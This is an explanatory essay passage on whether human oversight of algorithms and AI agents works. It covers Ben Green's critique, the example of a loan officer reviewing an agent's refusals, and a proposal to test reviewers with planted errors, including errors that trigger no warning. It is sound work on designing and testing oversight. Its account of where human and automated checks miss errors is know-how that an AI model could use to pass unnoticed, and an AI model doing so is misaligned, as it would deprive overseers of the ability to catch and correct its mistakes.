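In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies and argued that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. The evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies require, such as recognising a bad recommendation and overriding it. Green argued that the policies therefore create a false sense of security. They make it acceptable to use a faulty system because a person has the last word, and they let the agency and the vendor blame that person when something goes wrong.

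The loan officer with 200 refusals a day fits this description. His signature makes the process look safer than it is, and may help the bank argue that Article 22 doesn't apply.

One reply to Green's criticism is that agents will keep failing and someone has to deal with the failures. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, considers human oversight of agents necessary because they go wrong both in turning a goal into a plan and in carrying it out. But it rejects the idea that putting a person "in the loop" achieves oversight, and says builders have to design ways for that person to act. This position accepts much of Green's criticism and disagrees mainly about what can be fixed.

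The experiments give some support to the view that people's ability to catch errors is not fixed and depends partly on design. People found visible failures easily, and in the mazes they followed wrong advice less when explanations made the advice easy to check. Detection rates were still low in several of the settings that most resemble everyday work.

A second reply is to automate more of the checking, as Anthropic has done. This avoids fatigue, but Green's question then applies to the automatic check, because someone has to find out what it misses.

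Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and he wanted the public to have a say before adoption. He did not propose removing the people and keeping the algorithm. His argument is about governments. A private bank has no equivalent of democratic approval, but a regulator could still ask it for evidence that its oversight works.

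### Testing whether oversight works

*When Agents Act Unwatched* lists what oversight during a run requires: a limit on the agent's authority, a checkpoint that depends on the risk, an independent basis for the person's judgement, and a decision that really stops the action. A reviewer also needs enough time and knowledge to use them. The bank can test each condition that concerns the reviewer:

| Condition | What it means for the loan officer | How to test it |
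|---|---|---|
| **Time** | He can open the payslip before the next case arrives | Give some officers half as many cases and compare how many errors they catch |
| **Competence** | He knows that the threshold refers to income before tax | Give him cases with known errors and no time limit |
| **Authority** | He can stop a refusal without having to justify himself to three managers | Count how many of his overrides stand, and what happens to officers who override often |
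| **Independent information** | He sees the payslip and the application form as well as the agent's summary | Put an error in the summary but not in the documents, and see whether he finds it |

Planted errors are the most direct test, because the bank knows the right answer. Some should be errors that trigger no warning, such as using net pay in place of gross pay, since an officer who catches only failed calculations hasn't shown much. The test also needs cases without errors, or an officer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The bank must keep planted errors from reaching applicants. Anthropic did this in its own test by changing only the text that testers saw, so approving the dangerous command had no effect.

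The number and timing of the planted errors affect the result. If an officer catches 10 out of 20, his true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, so the bank would need more cases or pooled results from several officers. Planting an error in every fifth file would give quicker results, but officers would soon expect them and look harder than they do when 2% of files are wrong. Errors late in the day matter as much as early ones, because an officer who catches half of them at nine o'clock and almost none at four needs fewer files, and another training course is unlikely to help him.
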